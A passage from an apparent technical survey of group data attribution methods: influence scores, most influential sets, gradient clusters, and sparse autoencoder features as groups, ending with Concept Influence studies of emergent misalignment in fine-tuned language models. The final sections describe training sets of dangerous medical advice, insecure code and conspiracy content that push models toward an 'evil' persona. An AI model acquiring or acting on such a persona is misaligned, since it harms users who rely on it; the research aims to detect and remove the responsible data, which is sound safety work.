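|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Gradient similarity | 25.0 (0.13) | 33.3 (0.29) | | 13.3 (0.12) |
| CLIP similarity | 27.9 (0.18) | 42.9 (0.32) | 28.1 (0.18) | 15.2 (0.17) |
| Closed-form score | 29.5 (0.23) | 48.4 (0.37) | 28.1 (0.17) | 17.4 (0.15) |
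| DINOv2 similarity | 32.2 (0.22) | 51.6 (0.37) | 34.4 (0.22) | 18.2 (0.18) |
| Similarity in VAE space | | | 18.8 (0.12) | |

Plain DINOv2 similarity found the correct cluster most often in every column, and the closed-form score was close behind in the DINOv2 latent space. The VAE is an autoencoder trained to reconstruct images, and distances in its latent space reflect less of what images have in common. Similarity measured directly in that space did worst, and the closed-form score, which also depends on those distances, was further behind DINOv2 similarity there. The VAE results are less precise because they come from 128 images, compared with 512 for the DINOv2 space.

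DINOv2 similarity may have done well because DINOv2 had also defined the clusters. To test this, Briq and colleagues formed new clusters with CLIP and retrained the models, with the results shown in the last column. DINOv2 similarity still did slightly better than CLIP similarity, but every method became much less accurate. The choice of encoder therefore affects how predictable the groups' effects are, as well as what the groups contain.

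The retraining results used as ground truth are themselves noisy. When Briq and colleagues compared models trained with different seeds, the most influential cluster was the same only 25% of the time. DINOv2 similarity thus predicted the outcome of one round of retraining better than a second round did. Averaging over five seeds helped, but removing a random cluster still moved the images by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.72 for the most influential one. Some of that 0.58 is probably the effect of training again. Retraining on all the faces would have shown how much, and a baseline that always picks the largest cluster would also have been useful.

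The study also measures how far an image moves but not in which direction. A target function, such as the probability of a particular feature, could rise or fall, and we can't tell which from similarity to a cluster.

### Clusters of gradients

Gradient similarity was the weakest method in that study apart from random choice and, in its own latent space, VAE similarity. But Briq and colleagues used gradients to choose among clusters that an image encoder had formed, which is different from using gradients to form the clusters. Wang and colleagues show what changes in the second case. For a classifier's last layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is

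$$\nabla\ell(z)^\top\nabla\ell(z') = (y-p)^\top(y'-p')\;\, x^\top x',$$

where $x$ holds an example's features, $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ holds the predicted probabilities. Clustering the features uses only $x$. Gradients also depend on the errors $y-p$, and so on the labels.

If two nearly identical photographs are labelled "wolf" and "husky", and the model gives each class a probability of one half, the errors are $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Their dot product is $-\tfrac12$, so the photographs push the model in opposite directions. Clustering by gradient would separate them, but clustering by embedding would put them in the same group, where their influences may largely cancel in the group's score.

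To compare examples by influence and not just by raw gradients, Wang and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian by $M\Lambda^{-1}M^\top$, which keeps only 100 directions, and define the influence embedding

$$\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2}M^\top\nabla\ell(z).$$

The dot product of two examples' influence embeddings is the estimated influence of one example on the other's loss. If two test examples have similar embeddings, every training example must have a similar influence on both.

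Wang and colleagues use this to cluster *test* examples into error slices, which are sets of examples that the model gets wrong for the same reason. In 5,000 ImageNet test images, they found 25 slices on which the classifier's accuracy was at most 40%. One slice contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks. The training images that most increased the loss on this slice came from various classes but all showed a clock hand, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the model confuses clock hands with snakes. People would be unlikely to define this group in advance, and its theme is hard to see without the training images. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on looking at a few pictures, and they didn't test it by retraining the model without those training images.

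In tests on 1,235 models with planted errors, the method recovered the affected examples better than Domino in eight of the nine combinations of three error types and three data types. Domino groups examples using CLIP embeddings and the model's errors. On another benchmark, the method found more of the planted errors than the best earlier method (91% against 85%) but had a higher false discovery rate (15% against 7%).

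One can also compute the same embeddings for training examples and cluster them. The dot product of a cluster's summed embeddings with a test example's embedding is then the additive estimate for the cluster. The examples in such a cluster affect the model in similar ways, but someone still has to check whether they have anything in common that people would recognise. *Gradient Atoms* (2026), for example, decomposes the gradients of a fine-tuning dataset into sparse components and finds that the most coherent ones correspond to recognisable types of task. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters gradients to recover distinct modes, such as solutions written by different teacher models, from training data that doesn't label them.

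*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) looks for unknown themes by comparing vectors for changes in a model's behaviour on user prompts with vectors for training examples, then clustering the table of similarities. The clusters it highlights include changes in formatting, greater verbosity and a set of contaminated training examples. As with gradient clusters, a person has to read each cluster's members to name it.

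### Large influence is not the same as similarity

One way to build a group is to start with one training example and repeatedly add the example with the most influence on those already chosen. Fouilhé (2023) tried this in *Influence functions for global explainability of deep neural networks*, an internship report from the DEEL research project on dependable AI. On artificial data where one class formed two separate clusters, the method added every example in the first cluster before any from the second.

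On CIFAR-10, the groups varied a lot with the model and the starting image, and only some of them looked coherent. Fouilhé then tried a photograph of a car that has near-duplicates elsewhere in the training set. Its 25 nearest neighbours in the network's feature space included the near-duplicates, but the groups built by maximising or minimising influence did not. He had picked the photograph by hand and describes the CIFAR-10 results as ambiguous, so the example shows only that nearest-neighbour groups and influence groups can differ.

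Wang and colleagues' formula suggests why a search for high influence can find an unrelated example before a near-duplicate. Suppose the model's error is 0.01 on each of two near-duplicates and 0.9 on an unrelated car whose features are half as similar. The product of errors and similarity is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ for the near-duplicates and $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.0045$ for the unrelated car, which therefore has 45 times as much influence. Clustering the gradients would avoid this problem, since near-duplicates with the same label have nearly the same gradient.

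### The most influential set

Groups chosen for their large influence are more useful for finding out how fragile a result is. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask how much a study's conclusion could change if an analyst dropped at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the data:

$$\Psi_\alpha = \max_{|W| \le \alpha n}\; f(\hat\theta_{-W}) - f(\hat\theta).$$

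The group that achieves this maximum is the most influential set. Checking every group is infeasible, so Broderick and colleagues compute each example's influence and add up the largest positive ones, up to $\alpha n$ of them. They then repeat the analysis once without those examples. The actual effect of removing them is a lower bound on $\Psi_\alpha$, since $\Psi_\alpha$ is the maximum over all groups. If the conclusion changes, the analyst has proved that it is fragile, but if it doesn't, removing some other group might still change it.

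One of their examples is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original estimate of the effect of access to credit on household business profits was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. Removing one particular household was predicted to raise the estimate by 4.95, and actually removing it made the estimate positive, at 0.40. The linear prediction is almost exact here because, with only a treatment and a control group, a household's leverage is only one divided by the size of its group. Removing 15 households gave an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant benefit.

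Such fragility doesn't require outliers or a badly specified model. Let $\Delta$ be the change needed to overturn a conclusion, and let $\sigma$ be the noise, defined so that the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The approximate maximum change equals $\sigma$ times a number $T_\alpha$ that depends on the shape of the distribution of influences, so the method predicts a reversal when

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le T_\alpha.$$

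If the influences follow a normal distribution, $T_\alpha$ is about 0.027 for $\alpha = 1\%$. With a million observations, the standard error is $\sigma/1000$, so an estimate 26 standard errors from zero could still change sign after dropping 1% of the data. Collecting more data reduces the standard error but not $T_\alpha$.

Broderick and colleagues suggest being more careful about applying fragile results to somewhat different populations, rather than throwing the results out. Some of the findings they examined survived the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

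We learn little from the most influential set about what kind of data matters, because its members are grouped only by their effect on one target, and a different target would give a different set. Its influence is also high by construction, since even a dataset of pure noise has a most influential set. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) therefore studies the distribution of this maximum influence, to distinguish excessive influence from ordinary sampling variation. When the estimates are noisy, choosing the highest scores also favours examples whose influence the method has overestimated, so the model must be retrained to confirm the effect of a group chosen this way.

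### Why the top individual scores can miss it

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can miss the most influential set, because influences don't always add up. A regression through the origin with six points shows how. Two points are at $(1,-5)$, two at $(3,-1)$ and two at $(1,8)$, and the fitted slope is 0. We want to find the two points whose removal raises the slope most.

| Points removed | Sum of influences | Actual change in slope |
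|---|---|---|
| Both at $(1,-5)$ | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| One at $(1,-5)$ and one at $(3,-1)$ | 0.364 | 0.667 |
| Both at $(3,-1)$ | 0.273 | 1.500 |

The influences put these pairs in exactly the wrong order. The points at $(3,-1)$ lie close to the fitted line, so their gradients are modest, but they supply 18 of the 22 units of curvature. Once both are removed, the remaining data constrain the slope only weakly. Exact individual effects don't correct the order, because removing one point at $(1,-5)$ raises the slope by 0.238 and removing one at $(3,-1)$ raises it by 0.231.

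Hu and colleagues prove that both kinds of score can fail in ordinary linear regression, and that influence scores can miss even the most influential example when leverages differ. The scores are useless for some targets. For example, the training loss of an unregularised model has zero gradient at its minimum, so every example's influence on it is zero.

An adaptive greedy search removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates the scores and repeats. Hu and colleagues tested it with a linear regression on the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on MNIST. In all three tests and at every group size, the groups it found were more influential, on average, than those chosen from a single ranking. The drawback is that the model must be refitted after each removal, and the neural network also required averaging over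 five models.

However, the adaptive search also fails in the six-point example. It first removes a point at $(1,-5)$, which has the largest individual effect, and can't undo that choice. It then removes one at $(3,-1)$ and ends with a change of 0.667. Hu and colleagues prove that the search finds the best pair in certain cases of cancellation, but only if the most influential single example belongs to that pair.

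Huang and colleagues are more positive about the adaptive search. They compared several approximations on artificial and real regressions, and only the adaptive search passed every test. But they asked an easier question, which was whether dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient. A search can get this right without finding the best possible group.

For a single regression coefficient, there is now a fast exact method. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from the fact that the actual effect of removing a group $W$ is a ratio,

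$$\frac{\sum_{i\in W} g_i}{\sum_{i\notin W} x_i^2},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss (half the squared error). This is the Newton step for a single parameter, which is exact for squared error. Let $T$ be the sum of all the $x_i^2$. The ratio exceeds some value $\eta$ exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in W}\left(g_i + \eta\, x_i^2\right) > \eta\, T.$$

For a fixed $\eta$, the best group of size $k$ is therefore the $k$ examples with the highest values of $g_i + \eta x_i^2$. The method picks these, sets $\eta$ to the actual effect of removing them, and repeats until the group stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to the number of examples.

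In the six-point example, the search starts with $\eta = 0$ and picks the two points at $(1,-5)$, which have the largest gradients. Their actual effect is 0.5. With $\eta = 0.5$, the points at $(1,-5)$ score 5.5 and those at $(3,-1)$ score 7.5, so the search switches to the second pair, whose effect is 1.5. With $\eta = 1.5$, the choice stays the same, and the search ends at the true maximum.

The method also works for regressions with control variables, provided one first subtracts their estimated effect and doesn't re-estimate it after each removal. But it requires the measured quantity to be a ratio of two sums, which isn't true of a neural network's test loss.

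## Turning sparse autoencoder features into groups

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Grouping documents by these features lets a document belong to many groups at once, so a French poem about vaccines can be grouped with French text, with poetry and with writing about vaccines. Most of these groups also come with a short description. Clustering embeddings instead puts each document in exactly one group, and someone then has to work out what the members have in common.

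### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer represents every token as a vector of activations $x$. Single entries of this vector make poor categories, because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns $x$ into a much longer vector of feature activations,

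$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the entries to zero. The second half, the decoder, reconstructs the original vector from the few entries that remain:

$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ while keeping most features at zero. Only a few features can describe each token, so features tend to specialise in patterns that recur in text, such as mentions of dogs or common spelling mistakes, without anyone choosing the patterns in advance.

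Designs differ mainly in $\sigma$. A ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero, and its training loss penalizes the size of the activations. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token, and a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate cutoff for each feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines the public TopK autoencoders for the small model Pythia-70M, each of which keeps 16 of its 32,768 features at each token.

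Trained features don't come with labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) labels a feature by giving a language model ten random passages that activate it and ten that don't, then asking what the first ten have in common. A common check on a label is the detection score, which measures how well a language model can use the label alone to pick out which new passages activate the feature. Guessing would score about 0.5.

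### From features to groups

With a trained autoencoder, forming the groups takes five steps:

1. Run each training example through a language model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Apply the encoder to every token.
3. For each feature, keep its highest activation on any token in the example.
4. Count the feature as active in the example if this value exceeds a threshold $\tau$.
5. Put the example in the group of every active feature.

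The group for feature $j$ is therefore

$$W_j = \Big\{\, i \;:\; \max_t\, a_j(x_{i,t}) > \tau \,\Big\},$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the activation vector for token $t$ of example $i$.

Jiang and colleagues also use the maximum over tokens. A single token is then enough to put a document in a group, so a long article that mentions vaccines once may be grouped with articles that are entirely about them. Averaging over tokens would favour sustained themes, but it can hide a short, important passage. A feature that reaches 5 on one token of a 500-token document and is zero elsewhere has a maximum of 5 and an average of 0.01.

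### Overlapping groups, sums and means

Suppose a dataset has four examples with influences of 4 for A, 1 for B, 2 for C and 2 for D, for a total of 9. Three features fire on them as follows.

| Feature | Fires on | Sum of influences | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B, C, D | 5 | 1.67 |
| 3 | A, B, C, D | 9 | 2.25 |

The three sums add up to 18, twice the dataset's total, because every example is in two groups. In general,

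$$\sum_j \mathcal{I}_f(W_j) = \sum_i m_i\,\mathcal{I}_f(i),$$

where $m_i$ is the number of groups that contain example $i$. In real data this number varies a lot. With 16 active features per token, a document of 500 tokens could belong to as many as 8,000 groups, so long documents count more often than short ones. It therefore makes no sense to divide a group's score by the total over all groups and call the result that theme's share of the influence. Nor can we add the scores of two groups to estimate the effect of removing both. For features 2 and 3 that would give 14, but together they contain only the four examples, whose influences sum to 9.

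Dividing each example's influence equally among its groups would make the scores add up. The three features would get 2, 2.5 and 4.5, for a total of 9. But each score would then estimate the effect of halving the weight of the group's members instead of removing them. That suited Koh and colleagues' labelling functions but not the removal of whole documents.

The sum ranks the features 3, 2, 1, and the mean ranks them 1, 3, 2. The sum is the right score for estimating the effect of removing a whole group, but it has all the errors of the additive estimate. The mean is more useful for finding the largest effect per document removed. It is unreliable for small groups because one unusual document can put a rare feature first, as happens with feature 1 here. Reporting the group's size along with both scores makes this easy to spot.

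Very common features are a problem for either score. Feature 3 fires on everything, so its sum is the dataset's total and its mean is the dataset's average, whatever its label. Comparing the mean inside a group with the mean outside it is more informative. These means are 4 inside and 1.67 outside for feature 1, and 1.67 inside and 4 outside for feature 2. Feature 3 has no outside mean. Jiang and colleagues use a similar comparison to describe how two datasets differ. They subtract each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other, which cancels features that are equally common in both. The same subtraction would work for comparing the most influential documents with the rest of a training set.

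### Choices that change the groups

Suppose the highest activation of feature 3 is 2.0 in A, 0.3 in B and C, and 0.05 in D. With a threshold of 0, its group contains all four examples and has a sum of 9. With a threshold of 0.1, D drops out and the sum is 7. With a threshold of 1, only A is left, and the group is identical to that of feature 1. Activations differ in scale between features and between autoencoders, so the same threshold can exclude most examples for one feature and few for another. One way to adjust for this is to set the threshold at a percentile of each feature's activations.

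Low thresholds are especially fragile with a TopK autoencoder, because whether a feature fires on a token depends on how strongly the other features respond. Li found that the strongest feature left out usually missed the cutoff by very little. Turning off one feature at one layer changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected in 74% to 89% of cases. These experiments changed the model's internal activations rather than a dataset, but they suggest that weak activations are a poor basis for group membership. A threshold well above the usual cutoff should exclude most marginal cases.

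The number of features in the dictionary determines how finely the autoencoder divides a subject. A larger dictionary may replace one general feature with several specific ones. If feature 2 split into a feature for B and another for C and D, their sums would be 1 and 4. The original group ranked above feature 1, but neither part would. Removing one part's documents would also leave the other's in the training set, and the model could still learn much the same thing from them. Related features with small scores may therefore belong to a theme with a large effect.

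Some splits don't follow a meaningful boundary. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two features that fire on arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each looks like a sensible maths feature on its own, so examining features one at a time doesn't reveal that the split is arbitrary. Their system, which helps researchers check features and labels by hand, looks for pairs with similar decoder directions and shows their activating passages together. For group influence, one could merge such pairs and score the union.

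A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature fires in place of a general one. For example, a maths feature may not fire on algebra documents because an algebra feature fires instead. The group labelled "mathematics" would then exclude those documents, and its score would not include their influence.

#### Whose autoencoder?

The autoencoder can come from a different model than the one under study. In *Concept Influence*, a study of the training data behind misaligned behaviour, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compute influence for the language model Qwen2.5-7B but group its fine-tuning data with an autoencoder for a Gemma model. They use features from layer 20 and a threshold of 0.1. They chose autoencoders for their efficiency and simplicity, and don't claim that this is the best way to cluster the data.

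This works because the features only describe the documents, and the influence scores still come from Qwen. Jiang and colleagues make the same point about data analysis in general, noting that one "reader" model with one autoencoder can describe text from any source. Using a separate reader also lets researchers compare several models on the same groups. However, the reader may miss distinctions that matter to the model under study. If a group labelled "conspiracy theories" has a high score, we learn that those documents influence Qwen, but not that Qwen itself has a feature for conspiracy theories.

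Some features may also be missing. Jiang and colleagues use an autoencoder for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. It has 65,536 features, but they found labels for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that released it, removed many features related to harmful content. Someone looking for the data behind harmful behaviour could therefore miss the relevant groups.

### Would another training run give the same groups?

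Training an autoencoder with a different random seed can produce different features, because the initial weights are random. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

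The two autoencoders for Pythia-160M had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of them. The two for Llama 3 8B had 131,000 each and shared only 30%. On Pythia-160M, larger dictionaries lowered the overlap and longer training raised it. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

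| Autoencoder | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k=64$ | 52% | 10% | 89% |
| ReLU, similar sparsity | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors and used a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features. The ReLU version was much more reproducible but reconstructed the activations less accurately. More training didn't eliminate the instability in the TopK version, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

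Most of the unstable features would be of little use to someone looking for themes. They fired on fewer tokens, and their labels more often described surface details such as capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, later layers generally had fewer unstable features, though some Pythia models didn't follow this pattern. Paulo and Belrose found the lowest overlap in the earliest layers and the last one. A middle or fairly late layer therefore seems a reasonable choice, but neither study tested which layer gives the best groups for estimating influence.

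Gerasimov and colleagues also explain why a feature can disappear between runs without its information being lost. Two features could point north and east in one run and north-east and south-east in another, spanning the same plane even though no individual direction matches. In their data, the unstable features of different runs spanned similar subspaces, although the individual features rarely recurred. If the same holds for documents, a set of related features should give a more reproducible group than any one of them.

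An unstable feature doesn't make the influence estimate for its group less accurate, since the group is still a definite set of documents. But the list of groups changes from run to run, and with it the top-ranked theme. A claim that one feature is the most influential theme should therefore be checked with a second autoencoder. These studies compare directions, so the check should also compare which documents the groups contain.

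### Missing members and misleading labels

The passages that activate a feature don't show which similar passages fail to activate it. To find these, Tian, Tian and Hu gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature and asked for ten new ones like them (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

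Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the generated passages doesn't explain these failures, because people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that activated it. Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionary grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. These figures may be optimistic, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which made up 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature autoencoders.

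Grouping whole documents rather than single passages should reduce this problem, because a document can mention its subject several times. If a feature fires on each relevant passage independently with a probability of 50%, it will fire at least once in 87.5% of documents with three such passages. In practice the misses may not be independent, since the feature could miss every relevant passage in a document that uses unusual vocabulary.

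Labels are less reliable than the features. Paulo and Belrose report an average detection score of 0.72 for an autoencoder with 32,000 features, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Even 0.72 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Suppose a label classifies 72% of each kind correctly, but the feature activates on only 1% of passages. Out of 10,000 passages, 2,844 would fit the label, and only 72 of those would activate the feature. The group would then contain only a small fraction of the passages its label seems to describe.

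Kim and colleagues distinguish bad labels from bad features. A label may miss a pattern in spelling or grammar, or a shared context such as topic or tone, but the group is still usable with a better label. If a feature fires on passages with nothing in common, a new label won't help and the group should be discarded. To tell these cases apart, they compare labels from three language models, score each label in three ways, and have a person check selected features. Agreement between the language models is only weak evidence, because they may share biases.

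Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and some labels still got high detection scores. The features of a random network can respond to particular words, so a label may be correct about the text without being evidence that the model has learned the concept.

The simplest precaution for group influence is to relabel the features using passages from the training set under study. A feature labelled from web pages may respond to something more specific in a set of chat conversations. Jiang and colleagues relabelled the top 200 features before describing the differences between models' outputs. They also found that new labels improved document search when the labelling data resembled the documents.

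### Are they better than plain embeddings?

The main advantage of features over ordinary embeddings is that researchers can choose which properties to group by. Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems in three ways. For the grouping that used autoencoder features, they kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning" and clustered the solutions by shared features. They then had a language model assign each solution to a cluster using only the cluster descriptions, and measured how many it put in their original cluster.

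| Method | What the three clusters describe | Accuracy of each cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | Subject: time and distance, money, counting | 0.42, 0.94, 0.98 |
| Embeddings with an instruction to focus on reasoning style | Subject: time, money, counting | 0.52, 0.98, 0.88 |
| Reasoning features from the autoencoder | Style: "first" and "then", "so" and "since", direct calculation | 0.75, 0.55, 0.73 |

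The autoencoder found groups that the embeddings missed, even when the embedding model had instructions to look for them. But its clusters were less distinct on average, so the embeddings would be the better choice for grouping by subject. In a test on 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and style, the autoencoder again separated the paragraphs by the chosen property more precisely, while the embeddings kept grouping them by topic.

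The same difference appears in document search. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", embeddings returned a text about repetition, and the autoencoder returned one that repeated itself. This matters for training data because a model can learn a habit from documents that never mention it. The autoencoder matched or beat the other search methods overall and did best on chat data similar to its own training data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SAE features aren't designed to measure similarity and take more computation than embeddings. In their comparison of datasets, though, using a language model alone cost two to eight times as much as using SAE features.

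Their strongest example comes from the fine-tuning data for the language model Tulu-3. In a sample of 10,000 examples, they looked for features of the prompts that tended to occur with unrelated features of the responses. Prompt features for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting occurred with a response feature for "hope", because many solutions to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data for correlations didn't find this one. When they tested Tulu-3 on new prompts, they found that it had learned to use the phrase, mainly for problems with several parts and a named character, and sometimes even for coding questions. They had used the features to find a group of training examples that nobody had thought to look for. They didn't retrain the model without those examples, so the size of the group's effect is unknown.

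## Scoring semantic groups against a model behaviour

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues combined SAE features with influence scores to estimate how much whole themes in the training data contribute to a model's behaviour. They computed the influence of each training example on a behaviour, grouped the examples by SAE feature and ranked the features by total influence. They also changed the target function from the loss on a response to the activation of a direction inside the model.

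### Emergent misalignment

Their main test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Further training alone doesn't explain this, because harmless versions of the same datasets don't have a comparable effect, as Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, a related study by some of the same researchers. One explanation is that the bad examples strengthen an "evil" persona that the model learned earlier. Playing that persona lowers the loss on all the bad examples at once, and the model then plays it on unrelated questions too.

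The behaviour is a good test for attribution because searching the data for similar text won't find the cause. A set of wrong answers to maths problems contains nothing about revenge or world domination.

Kowal and colleagues used four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned.

| Dataset | Benign half | Misaligned half |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Opinions | Neutral answers to survey questions | Bias, invented statistics and conspiracy theories |
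| Bad Medical Advice | Safe advice that refers people to a doctor | Dangerous advice, such as skipping insulin doses |
| Insecure Code | Code that handles user input safely | Code with security holes |
| GSM8K Mistakes | Correct solutions to school maths problems | Solutions with faulty reasoning |

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each fine-tuned on each dataset for one epoch using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' responses from 0 to 100 for two traits, "evil" and sycophancy.

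### Influence on a concept

The usual target function would be the loss on one of the fine-tuned model's evil responses, which depends on every word of the response. If the response mentions privacy law, a harmless training example about privacy law may have a large influence just because it makes those words more likely.

Concept Influence uses a target that depends less on the wording. Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activations at one layer for a text $x$, and let $v$ be a direction that represents a concept. The target function is

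$$f_v(x;\theta) = v^\top a(x;\theta).$$

The direction can come from an SAE feature or from a probe, which is a direction fitted to distinguish texts with some property from texts without it. The main experiments use persona vectors, which are directions that earlier research had linked to traits such as evil. These vectors are at layer 20 of Qwen and layer 16 of Llama.

The rest of the calculation is the same as before:

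$$\mathcal{I}_v(k) = \nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} g_k, \qquad \nabla f_v(x) = J_x^\top v,$$

where $J_x$ holds the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters. Removing an example that promotes the evil persona should lower the activation, so its Concept Influence is negative. Its influence on the loss of an evil response is positive, because without the example the model would find that response less likely. To avoid confusion, the strongest promoters below are the examples that push the model furthest towards the trait according to whichever method is under discussion.

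The formula still depends on a text $x$ through $J_x$. Kowal and colleagues use the fine-tuned model's most evil response as $x$, or average the gradients over its five most evil responses. Concept Influence therefore reduces the effect of a response's wording but doesn't remove it.

It also leaves out the part of the network after the chosen layer. Parameters there can't change the chosen layer's activations, so their part of $\nabla f_v$ is zero. Kowal and colleagues approximate the curvature with EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent, so an example's effect on the later layers doesn't count toward its score. This would include any change in how those layers turn an evil activation into words.

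### Two faster approximations

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as ordinary influence. Kowal and colleagues show how simplifying it gives two much faster methods that other researchers had already used.

They begin by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix. By the chain rule, the part of an example's gradient that matters here is $J_k^\top \nabla_a \ell_k$, where $\nabla_a \ell_k$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations. This gives

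$$\mathcal{I}_v(k) \approx v^\top M\, \nabla_a \ell_k, \qquad M = J_x J_k^\top.$$

The next step is to replace $M$ with the identity matrix too, leaving $v^\top \nabla_a \ell_k$. For a single linear layer with activations $a = Wx$, this discards the factor $x^\top x_k$, the similarity between the layer's inputs for the test text and the training example, because $M$ is the identity multiplied by that factor. If two examples push the concept equally hard but have similarities of 0.9 and 0, only the first influences the test text, but both get the same score after the simplification.

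Training on an example moves the activations against $\nabla_a \ell_k$. Kowal and colleagues assume that this is roughly the direction from the model's own response $y'_k$ to the response in the training data, $y_k$. The result is Projection Difference:

$$v^\top\left[a(x_k, y_k) - a(x_k, y'_k)\right].$$

Here $x_k$ is the example's prompt, and a high score means the example promotes the behaviour. Vector Filter leaves out the model's own response and scores each example by $v^\top a(x_k, y_k)$.

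Vector Filter and Projection Difference can rank examples differently. Suppose the activation along the evil direction is 5 for one training response and 2 for another, while the model's own responses to the same prompts score 4.8 and −1. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher because it uses only the training responses' scores. Projection Difference subtracts the model's own scores, which gives 0.2 and 3, so it ranks the second example higher. The first example scores low because the model already responds to that prompt much as the training response does, and so has little to learn from it.

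| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4× |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2× |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1.0× |
| Ordinary influence | 1,161 | |

The times for the two slower methods exclude fitting the curvature, so the practical speedup is larger. The faster methods also work on the original model, before any fine-tuning.

Kowal and colleagues call the faster methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The derivation shows why they resemble it, but it replaces two matrices with the identity and doesn't bound the error from either replacement. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well the methods work.

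### Removing single examples

To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues ranked the examples in each dataset, removed some from the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained. Removing the strongest promoters lowered the trait score substantially in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more evil than training on the whole dataset. For Insecure Code, the evil score was about 1% with all the data and, according to their summary, around 10% with the selected subset. Part of this increase is expected, because half of the full dataset is benign and the subset presumably contains far fewer benign examples.

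Concept Influence did best on all four datasets for the evil trait in Qwen, and it beat ordinary influence for both evil and sycophancy. Projection Difference did best for sycophancy on the opinion and medical datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, so it helped to subtract what the model would have written anyway. On GSM8K Mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong calculation doesn't read as evil, so its activation along the evil direction is probably a poor guide to the effect of training on it.

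These results are hard to interpret because the data mixes benign and misaligned examples. A method can do well just by telling the two halves apart, and a good content filter might do that without estimating influence. Paulo and colleagues ran a harder test, in which every example is bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then removed 20% of the examples, selected in different ways, and retrained 12 times for each selection method. They scored examples both by influence and with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful prompts and responses. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions.

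| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
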